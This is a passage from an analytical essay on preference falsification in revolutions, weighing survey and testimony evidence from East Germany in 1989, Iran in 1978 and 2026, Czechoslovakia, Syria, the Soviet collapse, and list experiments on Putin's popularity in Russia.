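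Fear distorted the evidence, but so did the way surveys were framed and reported. Respondents to a youth survey in late 1985 were asked whether the main aim of US policy was to destroy socialism, and the report classed agreement as "clarity" about imperialism. *Der Direktor des Zentralinstituts für Jugendforschung äußert sich zur zunehmenden Entfremdung* (1988) records the institute's director complaining that November that officials were still making reports look better as they passed them up. He added that similar changes, perhaps even stronger ones, were surely under way among adults, but that nobody knew them precisely.

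### Asking the visitors

To learn what East German adults thought, the West German polling firm Infratest interviewed West Germans who had visited the East. Every year from 1968 to 1989, it asked visitors about the views of someone they had talked to privately there, called "Person X" in the questionnaire. *Sind wir ein Volk?* (Holtmann, Gabriel and colleagues, 2015) summarises the results of about 27,000 such interviews.

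These interviews come close to measuring preference falsification directly. In 1970, 39% of the ruling party's members were said to have joined to avoid difficulties, 28% for the advantages, and about a third out of conviction. In both 1972 and 1988, two-thirds of East Germans thought it wise to be careful about what they said in public.

Infratest's figures also suggest more long-standing opposition than the Leipzig surveys do. By the early 1980s, opponents of the system had grown to about 30% of the population. Roughly as many people supported it, and Infratest described most of the rest as adapted or resigned. In 1989 the share of opponents rose to nearly 40%, while the share who identified with the system fell by ten points to about 13%.

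Infratest's researchers trusted only the broad trends. An East German who spoke frankly to a West German relative was probably friendlier to the West than most, and the relative may have heard what he hoped to hear. The Leipzig questionnaires, which young people filled in under the eyes of a state institute, probably overstated support for the system. Both sources show the sharpest turn in the last years before the collapse, and their agreement is more credible because their biases are opposite. Together, they suggest that a substantial minority had opposed the system for years and that many others turned against it in the late 1980s.

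Some of the late converts had learned something new. In those years the government let more people visit the West, and a quarter of the travellers came home with a worse opinion of conditions in East Germany. They resemble the hypothetical nurse in Leipzig, except that she changed her mind because of a crowd and they changed theirs because they saw how well stocked the West was.

### Why the governments did not shoot

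Opposition had also existed in East Germany in 1953, when Soviet forces put down an uprising, and in Hungary in 1956. Slantchev and Matush therefore argue that the real surprise of 1989 was that well-armed regimes failed to defend themselves, not that people took to the streets. Specialists had been predicting unrest since the mid-1980s, but they assumed that the governments would crush it, as China's did in June 1989. This argument requires only that marching had become safer, not that the protests revealed hidden preferences or created new ones.

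It also exposes a gap in the theories of Kuran and Lohmann, which don't explain why the governments didn't disperse the first few hundred protesters before the cascade grew. Slantchev and Matush reject the usual explanation that the governments had lost control of their forces. The East German and Czechoslovak police broke up demonstrations when ordered to, and Soviet troops fired on protesters in Lithuania. On this view, the governments could have gone on repressing and chose to stop.

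They explain the choice with a mathematical model of a ruler who does not know how many citizens support him. Because he cannot tell friends from enemies, repression makes any political action dangerous, including action on his behalf. His supporters can stay at home, since the regime survives unless someone challenges it, but his opponents get nothing unless they act. Repression therefore reliably discourages supporters but may fail to discourage opponents. If the ruler is too weak to deter everyone except the most extreme opponents, he may do better to stop repressing, so that his supporters see that the regime is in danger and come out to defend him.

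Slantchev and Matush call this the authoritarian wager. The ruler wins it if his opponents are less committed than he feared. He loses power peacefully if he has overestimated his support. If both sides are large and determined, violent conflict follows.

The model assumes that a ruler overestimates his support, and the Leipzig figures on private opinion suggest why he might. A leader who thought in 1985 that most young people felt some loyalty to East Germany would have been right. By 1989 that belief would have been badly out of date, and his subordinates were prettifying their reports. But the model also implies that only fairly confident rulers take the gamble, while less confident ones keep repressing as hard as they can. Krenz, who was reading by early November that people had no faith in the leadership, does not look like a confident ruler. The argument that repression was a choice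 is more convincing than this explanation of why the governments chose as they did.

### The wish for one Germany

The journal APuZ (2019) warns against the view, common in West Germany, that the East was heading straight for unification in the autumn of 1989. Because East Germany no longer existed by the end of 1990, it is easy to assume in hindsight that the first marchers wanted unification.

The polls support the warning. In the second half of November 1989, the Leipzig institute (Zentralinstitut für Jugendforschung) helped run a survey of the general population, in which about 1,600 randomly selected people were interviewed in person. *Einheitserwartungen* (Banditt, 2019) reports that 46% favoured uniting with West Germany and a narrow majority opposed it. Support was even lower among the young, at 40% of pupils and apprentices and 20% of students, according to the institute's *Das politische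 Profil von Lehrlingen im November 1989* (1990). In the general population, support rose to almost 80% by January and February 1990 and reached 90% in August.

Meanwhile, the share who wanted East Germany to take the path of a better, reformed socialism fell from 86% in November to 56% two or three months later, while the share who wanted the capitalist path rose from 5% to 31%. In November, 46% favoured unification, so at least about three in ten people must have favoured both unification and reformed socialism. Some may have imagined a union with room for socialism, and others probably had not yet worked out what they wanted.

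These numbers suggest that rejection of the ruling party was widespread by the spring of 1989, before the crowds formed, so the events of that autumn largely revealed an existing preference. The wish for unification seems to have formed largely during those events, as hopes of reform faded and West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Kohl, put forward a ten-point plan for unity in late November.

A good deal of evidence supports the rival reading, that East Germans had long wanted unification but could not say so. The November interviews were face to face, which makes a forbidden opinion harder to admit than on an anonymous form. The Zentralinstitut für Jugendforschung's *Ergebnisse der DDR-repräsentativen Meinungsumfrage M1* (1989) places the survey just before the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, resigned on 3 December, so the old leadership was still in place. Infratest had found since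 the late 1970s that between 70% and 80% of East Germans combined a weak attachment to their own state with a strong orientation towards West Germany. In March 1989, when nobody was marching for unity, 78% of a sample of ninth- and tenth-graders said they felt completely German.

Fear alone cannot explain the November answers, though. By then people were willing to voice other opinions that had recently been dangerous. New Forum, an opposition movement only a few months old, was the most popular choice among pupils and apprentices, with 40%. Someone willing to tell the institute he would vote for New Forum was probably not too frightened to mention unification.

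The changes in the pupils' sense of belonging are even harder to explain as hidden preferences being revealed. The share who felt completely like citizens of East Germany rose from 56% in March 1989 to 72% in November, then fell to 44% in February 1990. The institute dropped the middle answer after the March survey, but only 7% had chosen it, too few to explain the rise. If these pupils had secretly wanted to join West Germany, their attachment to the East should have weakened as soon as they had more freedom. Many of them seem to have briefly hoped for a better East Germany and then given up on it over the winter.

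Each reading is probably true of some people. Some of the 46% had surely wanted unification for years, and so had some who still said no in November. But much of the rise to 80% seems to have come from people changing their minds as unification became possible and reform began to seem hopeless. By February crowds were also chanting for a united fatherland, so some of the pressure to conform now favored unification.

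### What the March vote measured

On 18 March 1990 East Germans finally had a secret ballot. Turnout was 93.4%, and the Alliance for Germany, which campaigned for rapid unification and the West German economic system, won 48% of the vote. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, describes the result as a mandate for a policy that led to swift reunification.

Banditt thinks the voters cared more about money. In a survey soon after the election, only about half of those who had voted for the Christian Democrats, the Alliance's largest party, wanted very fast unification. Among all supporters of unification who expressed a view on its pace, 65% preferred to take time. Yet 92% of respondents wanted the West German mark as soon as possible, as did about 80% of those who had voted for the renamed communists. A secret ballot is excellent evidence of which party people preferred, but it does not show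 which of the party's policies attracted their votes.

### Questions nobody asked

The November survey, where histories of East German opinion on unification often begin, was taken after the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November, so it cannot show what people thought in the summer. To learn that, an investigator has to rely on related questions. The Zentralinstitut für Jugendforschung's *Attitude of Young People to Social Questions and the FDJ 1989*, for instance, covered the need for the Wall and attachment to West Germany.

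Young East Germans had been warming to West Germany before the crowds formed. On a six-point scale of attachment to West Germany, 4% of students chose one of the top two points in 1979 and 10% did in 1989. Among older pupils in Leipzig, the share who fully agreed that West Germans were likeable rose from 19% to 31% between 1978 and 1988, while the share who said the same of East Germans fell from 39% to 28%. These attitudes would have made the idea of a single state easier to accept once somebody proposed it, but they don't show that young people already wanted one.

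Even a perfectly confidential survey in 1988 would have had trouble measuring support for unification by asking about it directly. Unification then seemed to require the Soviet Union to give up its most important ally, and many people had presumably never considered it a practical choice. Someone who had never considered it had no preference to hide. She might say no only because the idea seemed dangerous or absurd, or yes because it was pleasant to imagine.

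Researchers can also leave out an option that people would have liked. The November question offered "better, reformed socialism", the "capitalist path" and an unspecified "other path". Banditt considers "capitalist path" a loaded phrase for people brought up in East Germany. In June 1990 another institute offered three economic systems, one of them based on employees sharing in the ownership and running of their firms. That system came first for 41%, the West German system for 40% and a thoroughly reformed socialist system for 17%. Opinion had certainly moved since November, but some of the original 86% may have wanted a system like the shared-ownership one all along, and the November question didn't list it.

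## Judging testimony that minds changed during a revolution

Kurzman's case on Iran rests on what participants said during the revolution or after it, a different kind of evidence from the Leipzig questionnaires. He interviewed Iranians who had taken part and also draws on memoirs, newspapers, secret police reports and other researchers' interviews. He uses this material to argue against the idea that people enter a revolution with a fixed threshold for joining it.

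He imagines a pollster who tries to forecast a protest with three questions:

1. Are you in favour of protesting about this?
2. How many people would have to turn out before you joined them?
3. Do you think that many will come?

Threshold models generally treat each person's threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before that person would join, as constant and independent of the protest itself. Kurzman replies that people's thresholds may change drastically because the movement is growing. Suppose a shopkeeper says in spring that he would never march, but in autumn, after watching a huge crowd pass his shop, says he would march with ten thousand others. His threshold is then partly a result of the crowd it was supposed to explain.

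This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict a revolution, but it does not yet show that the shopkeeper changed his mind about the Shah. If only his answer to the third question changed, he has learned that other people are coming, which Kuran's model already allows for. Kurzman cites surveys of a Dutch union movement, a West German antinuclear movement and the East German revolution, all of which found that people who expected a bigger turnout were more likely to protest. A new answer to the second question may mean only that the shopkeeper has become braver. Supporting the creation account requires evidence that people changed their answer to the first question because they now wanted something they had not wanted before.

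### Three possible converts

Kurzman's most prominent example is Bazargan, a liberal opponent of the Shah. Bazargan had long favoured a constitutional monarchy, and still did in early September 1978, when he said, "I don't believe that religious scholars can run a government." He met Khomeini outside Paris on 22 October, and that month he allied himself with Khomeini.

Bazargan's account of the meeting, in a 1983 memoir, suggests that he changed his tactics more than his aims. The objections he remembers making were about feasibility. He told Khomeini that the Americans would not allow a revolution, and that logic and truth might be enough in the clerical circles of Najaf and Qom but not in international politics. Khomeini considered the matter closed. Bazargan could then join a movement that was growing without him, or stand aside. Someone who still preferred a constitutional monarchy might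 well have joined, and nothing Bazargan recalls of the conversation shows him changing his mind about government by clerics.

The memoir is not neutral either, because by 1983 Bazargan had served as Khomeini's first prime minister and resigned, which gave him reason to dwell on his early doubts. But a year later he said he had failed to foresee the revolution because he had misjudged American support for the Shah, which is again a mistake about what was possible.

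An anonymous leftist woman makes a better witness, because she was describing demonstrations that had begun only two weeks earlier. Millions had marched, and she "saw that Islam is a great religion, because it makes all things possible." She had clearly changed her mind about Islam, but perhaps not about the Shah, whom a leftist had probably opposed already. The reason she gives is that the march had shown her what religion could achieve. She resembles the hypothetical nurse in Leipzig, who learned something from the size of a crowd.

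The third case is a woman in Tehran who became an Islamist activist. Her husband told a newspaper that until a year before she had had nothing to do with such things, and that her "biggest problem was clothes", which came from London along with her cosmetics. Nothing suggests that she had secretly opposed the Shah, so she comes closest to what the creation account requires. But we have only her husband's account, and he may not have known what she thought about politics. Nor is an interest in clothes evidence of loyalty to the monarchy. The newspaper also appeared on 8 February 1979, when Khomeini was back in Tehran and the old regime was three days from falling, and by then it was prudent to look like his supporter.

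### Participants who say the feeling was already there

Some of the testimony Kurzman quotes fits the revelation account better than his own. One demonstrator recalled "a sort of fear" that was strongest in the public services. The demonstrator said that after the demonstrations and killings of 8 September 1978, "people expressed their inside on the outside" and no longer feared their superiors or subordinates. A worker at a cement factory near Isfahan said he spoke up "when I was certain that the people were not for the shah".

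The cement worker sounds like someone from Kuran's model, with a private opinion and a threshold for voicing it. But he could also have been waiting to see who would win. He gave the interview after the revolution, when a former loyalist had good reason to present himself as an opponent who had been waiting for others to protest.

Most testimony from the winning side of a revolution is biased, because people gain by having opposed the old regime all along and are tempted to say their opposition began earlier than it did. Someone who admits to a late change of heart gives up that advantage and deserves a little more belief. An Islamic revolution complicates this because a movement that wants converts also honours them, so the leftist woman would hardly have been embarrassed to say she had discovered Islam.

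Conversion stories can also follow a convention. Kurzman himself cites the sociologist Francesca Polletta's work on the sit-ins of the early 1960s, in which Black American students and their supporters occupied segregated lunch counters. Participants said "It was like a fever" and described the protests as a complete surprise, although activists had done much organising beforehand. Polletta argues that stories of spontaneity expressed the protesters' identity and helped to recruit others. An Iranian who said that the crowd had swept him away may have been telling the truth, but people like to tell that kind of story about revolutions.

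People's memories also change to fit the outcome. Some of the Shah's advisers later claimed that they had foreseen the revolution and bravely warned him. During the Iranian protests of June 2009, Kurzman predicted that within a year people would call the result inevitable, whatever it turned out to be.

### Kurzman's defence of testimony

Kurzman lists the usual reasons for distrusting what participants say. Other scholars cannot check one researcher's sense of what people felt, participants may not report their feelings truthfully, they often misunderstand their own minds, and they know too little about other people. He answers that all but the last apply equally to evidence that looks more objective. For example, unemployment statistics add up the statements of people who claim to be looking for work, and researchers first judged lie detectors accurate largely because the results agreed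 with suspects' confessions.

Kurzman also argues that anyone who explains a revolution attributes thoughts and feelings to the people in it, even if the explanation is about economics or institutions. Saying that Iranians rebelled because the state had weakened, for example, assumes that enough of them noticed an opportunity. Kurzman finds a few comments to that effect from liberals in 1977, and one speech by Khomeini, but nothing after the crackdown that November. By the same reasoning, anyone who says that hidden opposition caused the revolution is attributing secret opposition to millions of people, and needs evidence for it.

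That demand is fair, but it is awkward for Kuran because his accounts of secret resentment in Iran also date from after the Shah's fall. The comparison with unemployment statistics is less helpful because people who say they are looking for work are not recalling a revolution whose winner they know.

Some of Kurzman's evidence dates from the revolution itself. In November 1978 the Shah's security police reported that "everyone is asking everyone what is going to happen". Khomeini's delegates in Tehran kept no minutes until after the victory, because they still feared the monarchy. Kurzman calls this state of mind confusion, meaning that people no longer know the rules, let alone who will win. He thinks unrest puts preferences under stresses absent from ordinary life.

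He may well be right, but most of this evidence is about what people expected. A person can be certain that she wants the Shah gone and have no idea whether he will go. The evidence from the time therefore shows that people were confused, but there is little evidence that they changed their minds about what they wanted, which is the claim that most needs support.

Individual stories are also hard to generalize to a whole population. Yee (2010), reviewing Kurzman's *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran*, quotes his estimate that more than 10% of the country, or several million people, marched against the Shah on 10 and 11 December 1978. The testimony makes it likely that the revolution changed some minds, but it can't show whether converts made up a twentieth of the marchers or half of them.

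### Growing braver without changing sides

Interviews from Czechoslovakia support Kurzman's claim that willingness to protest varies during a revolution. For *The 'Velvet Revolution' and the Limits of Rational Choice Models* (1999), Saxonberg interviewed former student leaders and activists from Civic Forum, the movement Václav Havel founded in November 1989. He held the interviews in the springs of 1992 and 1993. He concludes that the value of taking part changed over time, and in different ways for different students.

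The leaders stayed active for months, and some tried harder when the danger grew. About 80 students slept in one faculty building while rumours of a military attack spread. A second group visited factories and handed out pamphlets. Most of the leaders said this group grew in the second week, when violence had become unlikely, and shrank sharply after three or four weeks. The rest came to a few meetings and demonstrations and then, in Saxonberg's account, treated the strike as an extended holiday and went back to the mountains.

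Saxonberg's figures are estimates that his interviewees made from memory two or three years later, and he thinks they could easily have been wrong by 20–30%. He still trusts the large differences between faculties, such as between one where 80% of students were active at some point and another where fewer than 15% were. The interviews also helped him interpret attendance figures. More students came to the second weekly meeting than to the first, which could have been misread as growing support, but the leaders explained that many students had been away in the mountains on the first weekend.

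A student who went skiing in December had become less willing to protest, but her opinion of the regime had presumably not changed. Her willingness could also have risen in November without a change of opinion. The interviews are therefore evidence against fixed thresholds, but we can learn little from them about whether political views changed. Such changes are more plausible in the case of the factory visits. Students brought films of the police beating demonstrators, and famous actors to get them past the guards. Saxonberg thinks that people were rather easy to mobilise once they knew what was happening. Some workers may have needed only the news that others were protesting, while others may have turned against the government when they saw the films.

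In *Moral Identity and Protest Cascades in Syria*, Pearlman (2016) describes how the first protesters can change the people who watch them. She draws on interviews with displaced Syrians, mostly in Jordan and Turkey in 2012 and 2013, about the demonstrations they had joined. The first protesters reminded bystanders of their ideals, and some felt they had to follow to respect themselves. Others saw the joy of people acting freely and wanted to feel it too. When the first protesters suffered for protesting, onlookers felt obliged to do their share.

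In Kuran's terms, these Syrians came to care more about integrity, the satisfaction of acting on what one believes. His simplest formula gives integrity and reputation equal weight, so a person with a private preference of 0.7 joins once 30% of the population supports the opposition. If integrity comes to count double for her, the sums are:

- Siding with the government: (1 − S) + 2 × 0.3
- Siding with the opposition: S + 2 × 0.7

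She now joins at 10%. Her threshold has fallen twenty points because of what other protesters did, but her private preference is still 0.7. Doubling the weight of integrity also keeps a loyalist at 0.2, who would previously have given in at 80%, from ever joining. So Kurzman can be right that thresholds depend on the protest even if nobody has changed sides.

Pearlman's interviewees had less reason than the Iranians to flatter a victorious movement, since the Syrian uprising had not won. But they were refugees, many of them probably surrounded by other opponents of the government, and government loyalists were less likely to be among them. Their stories had also had time to converge. *Narratives of Fear in Syria*, Pearlman's related study of 200 Syrian refugees, finds that individual accounts formed a collective narrative about changes in political fear. Either shared experience or months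 of telling one another what had happened would produce such a narrative.

### A demand that few had considered

The break-up of the Soviet Union is a stronger candidate for events creating a new preference. Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness, began in late 1986. In *Nationalism and the Collapse of Soviet Communism*, Beissinger (2009) writes that until then the wish to secede was marginal even in the Baltic republics, where people had come to see Soviet rule as unchangeable. He argues that the nationalist protests of the following years helped to transform existing identities as well as express them.

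Beissinger's evidence includes a collection of protests from press sources. According to Governance Across Borders' *Bordercrossing Books* (2013), it covers 6,663 demonstrations and 2,177 mass violent events between January 1987 and December 1992, plus 185 demonstrations from the previous 22 years. Beissinger compared demonstrations with nationalist but not democratic demands to those with democratic but not nationalist demands. The nationalist demonstrations were almost three times as frequent and drew ten times as many participants.

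However, counts of demonstrators cannot show when people formed their opinions. Glasnost gave every cause more room, and we would also expect nationalism to draw far larger crowds than the rest if resentment of Moscow had been building for decades. Even if the demand for independence was new, the grievances were old. Beissinger himself traces nationalism's appeal partly to the brutality of Stalin's rule, and notes that the Soviet Union had taken in the Baltic peoples by force.

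Much of what changed was people's sense of what could happen. Beissinger, in *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State*, writes that in 1987 even most dissidents could not imagine a Soviet collapse, and that before 1990 the vast majority of citizens found the break-up inconceivable. An Estonian who had never considered independence, like an East German who had never considered unification, was not hiding a wish for it. But she might have accepted it at once if someone had offered it to her in 1986, safely and without a fight. Her later support for independence would then be closer to a revealed preference than the newness of the demand suggests.

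Asking her years later would not settle the matter, because by then independence would seem inevitable in hindsight. Beissinger writes, "In history winners take all, including the explanation of their own victory." He points out that few observers called the Soviet Union an empire before it fell, and almost everyone did afterwards. Its former citizens may similarly have revised their memories of what they had wanted from it.

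### Iranian opinion in 2026

Outsiders are again sure they know what Iranians want. Protests began in December 2025, and the authorities killed thousands of demonstrators in January. The United States and Israel attacked the country on 28 February. In April, Kurzman pointed out in *What We Still Don't Know About Iran, and Why It Matters* (2026) that an internet shutdown had left the world without systematic information on public opinion there. A gigabyte of uncensored data cost more than the average monthly income. Iranians abroad tended to assume that people at home agreed with them, and Kurzman attributed this to which people they could reach.

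He described one scenario in which Iranians overwhelmingly supported the war, because they had protested for decades and every peaceful route to change was closed. In another, few supported it, because Iranians were nationalistic, feared for their families or could not bear the violence. He guessed that opinion was divided and had become more negative as the violence went on, but added, "I don't know, and neither does anyone else."

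*Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) reports a survey of 31,450 people inside Iran, conducted in June after internet access had returned. Respondents took part anonymously, using tools that bypass censorship. GAMAAN, the Dutch foundation that ran the survey, has asked about political orientation since 2021. The table gives the percentage choosing each of three options; respondents could also choose gradual reform or none of these.

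| | Feb 2022 | Dec 2022 | Feb 2024 | June 2024 | Sept 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime change first | 41.5 | 60.1 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 41.3 | 46.6 |
| Transition away from the Islamic Republic | 21.2 | 16.2 | 25.2 | 24.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| Principles of the Islamic Revolution | 18.3 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 11.8 | 9.2 |

The December 2022 survey took place during the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests. Support for regime change was nearly 19 points higher than in February, but that entire gain had disappeared by early 2024. The protests may have persuaded people who later became discouraged. They may also have made long-standing opponents more willing to state their views until repression silenced them again. But the first two rows together show that a majority wanted to leave the Islamic Republic in every survey, so most of the opposition did not depend on that winter's protests.

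Support for the principles of the revolution, by contrast, fell by more than a third in 2022 and never recovered. The drop lasted too long to be a passing mood. People may have lastingly changed their minds about a government that had killed protesters. Or fewer loyalists may have taken the survey from then on, which could happen because each round reached a largely new set of people.

The 2026 survey also asked people to recall their earlier views. About 38% said they had supported foreign military intervention both before and after the war, and 27% said they had opposed it both times. Another 8% said they had moved from support to opposition, and 4% the other way. This agrees with Kurzman's guess that opinion was divided and had become somewhat more negative. But few people reported any change, and some of those who reported the same view both times may have adjusted their memory of February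 to match what they thought in June.

Some respondents were still afraid even though the survey was anonymous, and a quarter would not say whether they had joined the January protests. Another quarter said they had. Maleki calculates that this represents about 14 million people, although some assessments put turnout at several million on the biggest days. He suggests that many took part only briefly or in small local actions. Some may also have said they joined protests that they had only supported.

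The bigger doubt is whether the respondents were representative. In the raw sample, 77% were men, 95% lived in towns and cities, and 68% had been to university. Only 8% were under 30, compared with 28% of the literate population aged 15 and over. Maleki weighted the answers to correct for this, which reduced the effective sample to about 6,200. Weighting cannot correct for differences of opinion between people who use these tools and otherwise similar people who don't.

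Maleki compared the online results with face-to-face interviews from 2020. In both surveys, 78% of people called work very important, and the figures for family and friends were fairly close. But 69% called religion very important when speaking to an interviewer, compared with 22% online. Fear of the interviewer could explain much of that gap, but so could six years of real change or the online survey reaching too few religious Iranians.

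## Separating changed minds from changed answers in surveys

Maleki's online and face-to-face surveys differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of fear. A list experiment reduces this problem by randomly dividing the respondents of a single survey. It estimates how many people hold an opinion without requiring anyone to admit it. Russia is a good place to judge how well this works because researchers there have also used panels, which interview the same people more than once, and framing experiments, which describe a fact to different people in different ways.

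President Vladimir Putin's approval rating rose from the mid-60s to the mid-80s after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. It jumped again after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The puzzle in Russia is whether the new supporters are hiding their opposition, whereas in Iran and East Germany it was whether the new opponents had been hiding theirs all along.

### How a list experiment works

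Suppose 1,000 people see the names of three politicians and report how many they support, but not which ones. Their average is 1.2. Another 1,000 people, picked at random from the same sample, see those three names plus the president's, and their average is 1.9. Chance aside, the two groups differ only in the list they saw, so the extra 0.7 means that about 70% of people support the president. Someone who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether she supports him, because she could mean any two of the four.

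In January 2015, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues asked Russians how many leaders on a list they supported (*Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, 2023). The list named the leaders of three tame opposition parties, and some respondents saw a version that also included Putin. The average count was 1.11 without him and 1.92 with him, so an estimated 81% supported him. When asked directly, 86% said they did. The five-point gap could easily be chance, so the experiment gave little sign that Russians were pretending.

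The extra privacy makes the estimate less precise. With about 1,600 respondents, the direct figure was accurate to within about 2 points and the list figure only to within about 10. The privacy also fails at the ends of the scale. A man who supports none of the four has to answer "zero" to be truthful, which reveals that he does not support Putin. If he is frightened, he may answer "one" instead, which inflates the estimate of Putin's support. Frye and colleagues worried about this because most Russian politicians are unpopular, but they found little evidence that it changed their results much.

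### Artificial deflation

A bigger problem is that people tend to undercount, and more so on longer lists, which researchers call artificial deflation. If people miss an average of 0.05 names on a list of three and 0.15 on a list of four, the experiment understates the president's support by ten percentage points, although nobody has lied. Pretended support would also make the list figure lower than the direct one, so it is easy to confuse with undercounting.

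To check for deflation, Frye and colleagues ran a placebo test with the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro, whom Russians had no evident reason to lie about. Asked directly in 2015, 60% of respondents said they supported him, but the list estimate was nine points lower. This was weak evidence on its own, because the 95% interval for the gap ran from 19 points below the direct answer to 2 points above it, according to a policy memo by Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2022). Later placebo tests gave stronger evidence. The table gives the percentage supporting each politician, with lists of other politicians for comparison.

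| | Direct question | List | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, March 2015 | 88 | 79 | −9 |
| Castro, March 2015 | 60 | 51 | −9 |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63 | 44 | −19 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56 | 34 | −22 |
| Leonid Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61 | 39 | −22 |
| Pavel Grudinin, June 2021 | 30 | 18 | −12 |
| Alexei Navalny, March 2021 | 22 | 23 | +1 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84 | 63 | −21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54 | 40 | −14 |

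The placebo tests give reason to doubt that about a fifth of Russians were pretending to support Putin in 2021, as the figures for him alone would suggest. The same reasoning would imply that a fifth were also pretending to admire Castro and Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who died in 1982, and that nobody minded admitting to support for Navalny, the opposition leader whom the authorities had jailed in January 2021. Frye and colleagues find it simpler to suppose that the lists deflate support and that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested, though they do not rule out some pretence.

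One could try to correct for deflation by subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's. This leaves no hidden opposition in March 2015 or March 2021, and seven points in June 2022. But each gap from 2021 and 2022 is uncertain by about nine points or more, so the difference between two of them is uncertain by about thirteen. The correction also assumes deflation is the same for every politician. If it were, Navalny's real support in 2021 would have been around 40%, twice what people told interviewers. That is possible, since supporting him was dangerous, but deflation may not have affected his figure.

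Random mistakes might explain such differences, since in one model they pull estimates towards 50%, lowering high figures and raising low ones. The placebo results do not fit this well. The figure for Grudinin, a Communist presidential candidate, started at 30% and fell, while Castro's started close to 50% and fell a long way. Nobody has fully explained the deflation.

Changing the type of list did not help. In June 2022 Frye and colleagues replaced the other politicians with statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level", and respondents counted how many applied to them. The list estimate for Putin was 29 points below the direct answer, and the estimate for Castro was 31 points below.

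### Did Crimea win people over?

In *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade?*, the political scientist Henry Hale (2021) concludes that three quarters of those who rallied to Putin after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 were engaged in "at least some form of dissembling". He sees the surge as one of Kuran's cascades in reverse, with people claiming to support the ruler because they thought others expected it.

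His evidence comes from a national panel survey that interviewed 1,682 people in 2012, soon after a presidential election, and 1,027 of the same people in 2015. The study's *Supplementary Materials* (2021) define a rallier as someone who did not report voting for Putin in 2012 but said in 2015 that they would vote for him if the election were held again tomorrow. A *dissembling* rallier also claimed in 2015 to have voted for Putin in 2012. Judging by the sample sizes, there were about 276 ralliers, of whom about 210 were dissembling.

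The three quarters therefore changed their account of a past vote, but in 2015 they were not necessarily lying about what they thought of Putin. A woman might have voted for the Communists in 2012 and been thrilled by the annexation. Three years later she is embarrassed to have opposed Putin, or misremembers, and says she voted for him. Hale would count her as a dissembler, although she sincerely changed her mind. His definition may even include people who were telling the truth in 2015, such as a Putin voter who had refused to name her choice in 2012.

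Hale also used a list experiment, which helped him establish that people were deliberately misreporting their votes, according to Costik's summary in *Increased but Insincere Support?* (2022). But Frye and colleagues took the statements in their 2022 list for Putin from Hale's, and a similar placebo list produced an estimate of Castro's support 31 points below the direct answer. Hale's list had four ordinary statements rather than three, so the deflation in his estimate may have been larger or smaller. He would have needed his own placebo to know how much of the gap came from lying.

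Hale used another experiment in the 2015 survey to test whether the dissemblers were also insincere about the present. Some respondents rated their trust in Putin from 0 to 10. Others answered the same question with the words "now that Crimea has rejoined the Russian Federation" added. Hale reasoned that anyone whom Crimea had truly won over would report more trust after this reminder. Among 277 people he classed as sincere supporters, the reminder raised trust considerably. Among 97 dissemblers, it had no significant effect, and average trust was slightly lower with the reminder.

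This supports Hale's view only weakly. With 97 people in two groups, only a large effect would have shown up. Their average without the reminder was already about 9 out of 10, which left little room for an increase, although the sincere supporters' average started slightly higher and still rose. Most importantly, people converted by Crimea might think of it whenever anyone mentioned Putin, and so need no reminder. Hale calls the result far from definitive.

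Another of his results suggests that social pressure and sincere support can go together. The share of Russians who thought that most people approved of Putin rose from 47% in 2012 to 84% in 2015. Compared with people who never rallied, and with other factors held constant, those who held this belief in 2015 were 29 points more likely to be dissembling ralliers and also 29 points more likely to be sincere ones. Perhaps the apparent consensus persuaded some people and led others to hide their views. Or people who came to like Putin may have assumed that everybody else did too.

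### An emotional change

Samuel Greene and Graeme Robertson also had a panel on either side of the annexation, and in *Affect and Autocracy* (2020) they describe a broad change in how Russians felt. They first interviewed people in October 2013, five months before the annexation, and interviewed them again in July 2014. The Moscow Times' *Putin and the Passions* (2018), which Greene and Robertson wrote, gives these percentages:

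| | October 2013 | July 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Proud of Putin | 15 | 37 |
| Putin made them hopeful | 22 | 44 |
| Trusted Putin | 25 | 46 |

The same people also thought the economy had improved and corruption had fallen, although neither was true. Those most caught up in the events were the most likely to feel better about the country. Greene and Robertson argue that Crimea made people feel part of something larger than themselves, through television news and talking politics with friends and family. According to the study's appendix, *Building Autocracy From Above and Below*, people who often discussed politics felt no warmer towards Putin than others did before the annexation, but felt warmer than others afterwards. This is consistent with a feeling that spread through conversation, although people who were already excited would also have talked more.

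Respondents may have faked the emotion, but their selective answers, like those of the Leipzig apprentices in 1985, are hard to explain by fear alone. Someone who wants to look loyal has to say that he approves of the president, but he hardly needs to add that petty corruption has declined. Even at the height of the surge, more than half of the respondents did not say they were proud of Putin, hopeful because of him or trusting. But a cautious person might give a cheerful answer to every question about the country, which would produce the same pattern.

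The sample also limits how far these results apply. The online survey was restricted to people in big cities who had some higher education and enough money for basic needs. About 11% of a national sample would have qualified. Greene and Robertson chose this group so that the sample would include many opponents of the government. Only about 700 of the roughly 1,200 original respondents answered the second survey, but those who dropped out had rated Putin much the same as those who stayed.

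Hale accepts that Crimea caused real emotion, but suggests that it did so mostly among people who already supported Putin. In his view, new supporters then joined them, and up to three quarters of these newcomers were insincere. Greene and Robertson's panel gives some reason to doubt this division. It began with many more critics of Putin than supporters, yet 46% trusted him by July 2014. It would be surprising if that group contained no former critics. Both panels are compatible with Crimea having made many existing supporters more enthusiastic, converted some opponents and led others to feign support, but neither shows how many people were in each group.

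### Telling people that the president is less popular

In both panels, beliefs about Putin's popularity changed at the same time as television coverage, national pride and much else. *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2023) isolated those beliefs with an experiment in four surveys between November 2020 and September 2021. At the time, about two thirds of Russians told pollsters that they supported Putin. This was a clear majority but far below the figures after Crimea, so the researchers could describe it favourably or unfavourably without deceiving anyone.

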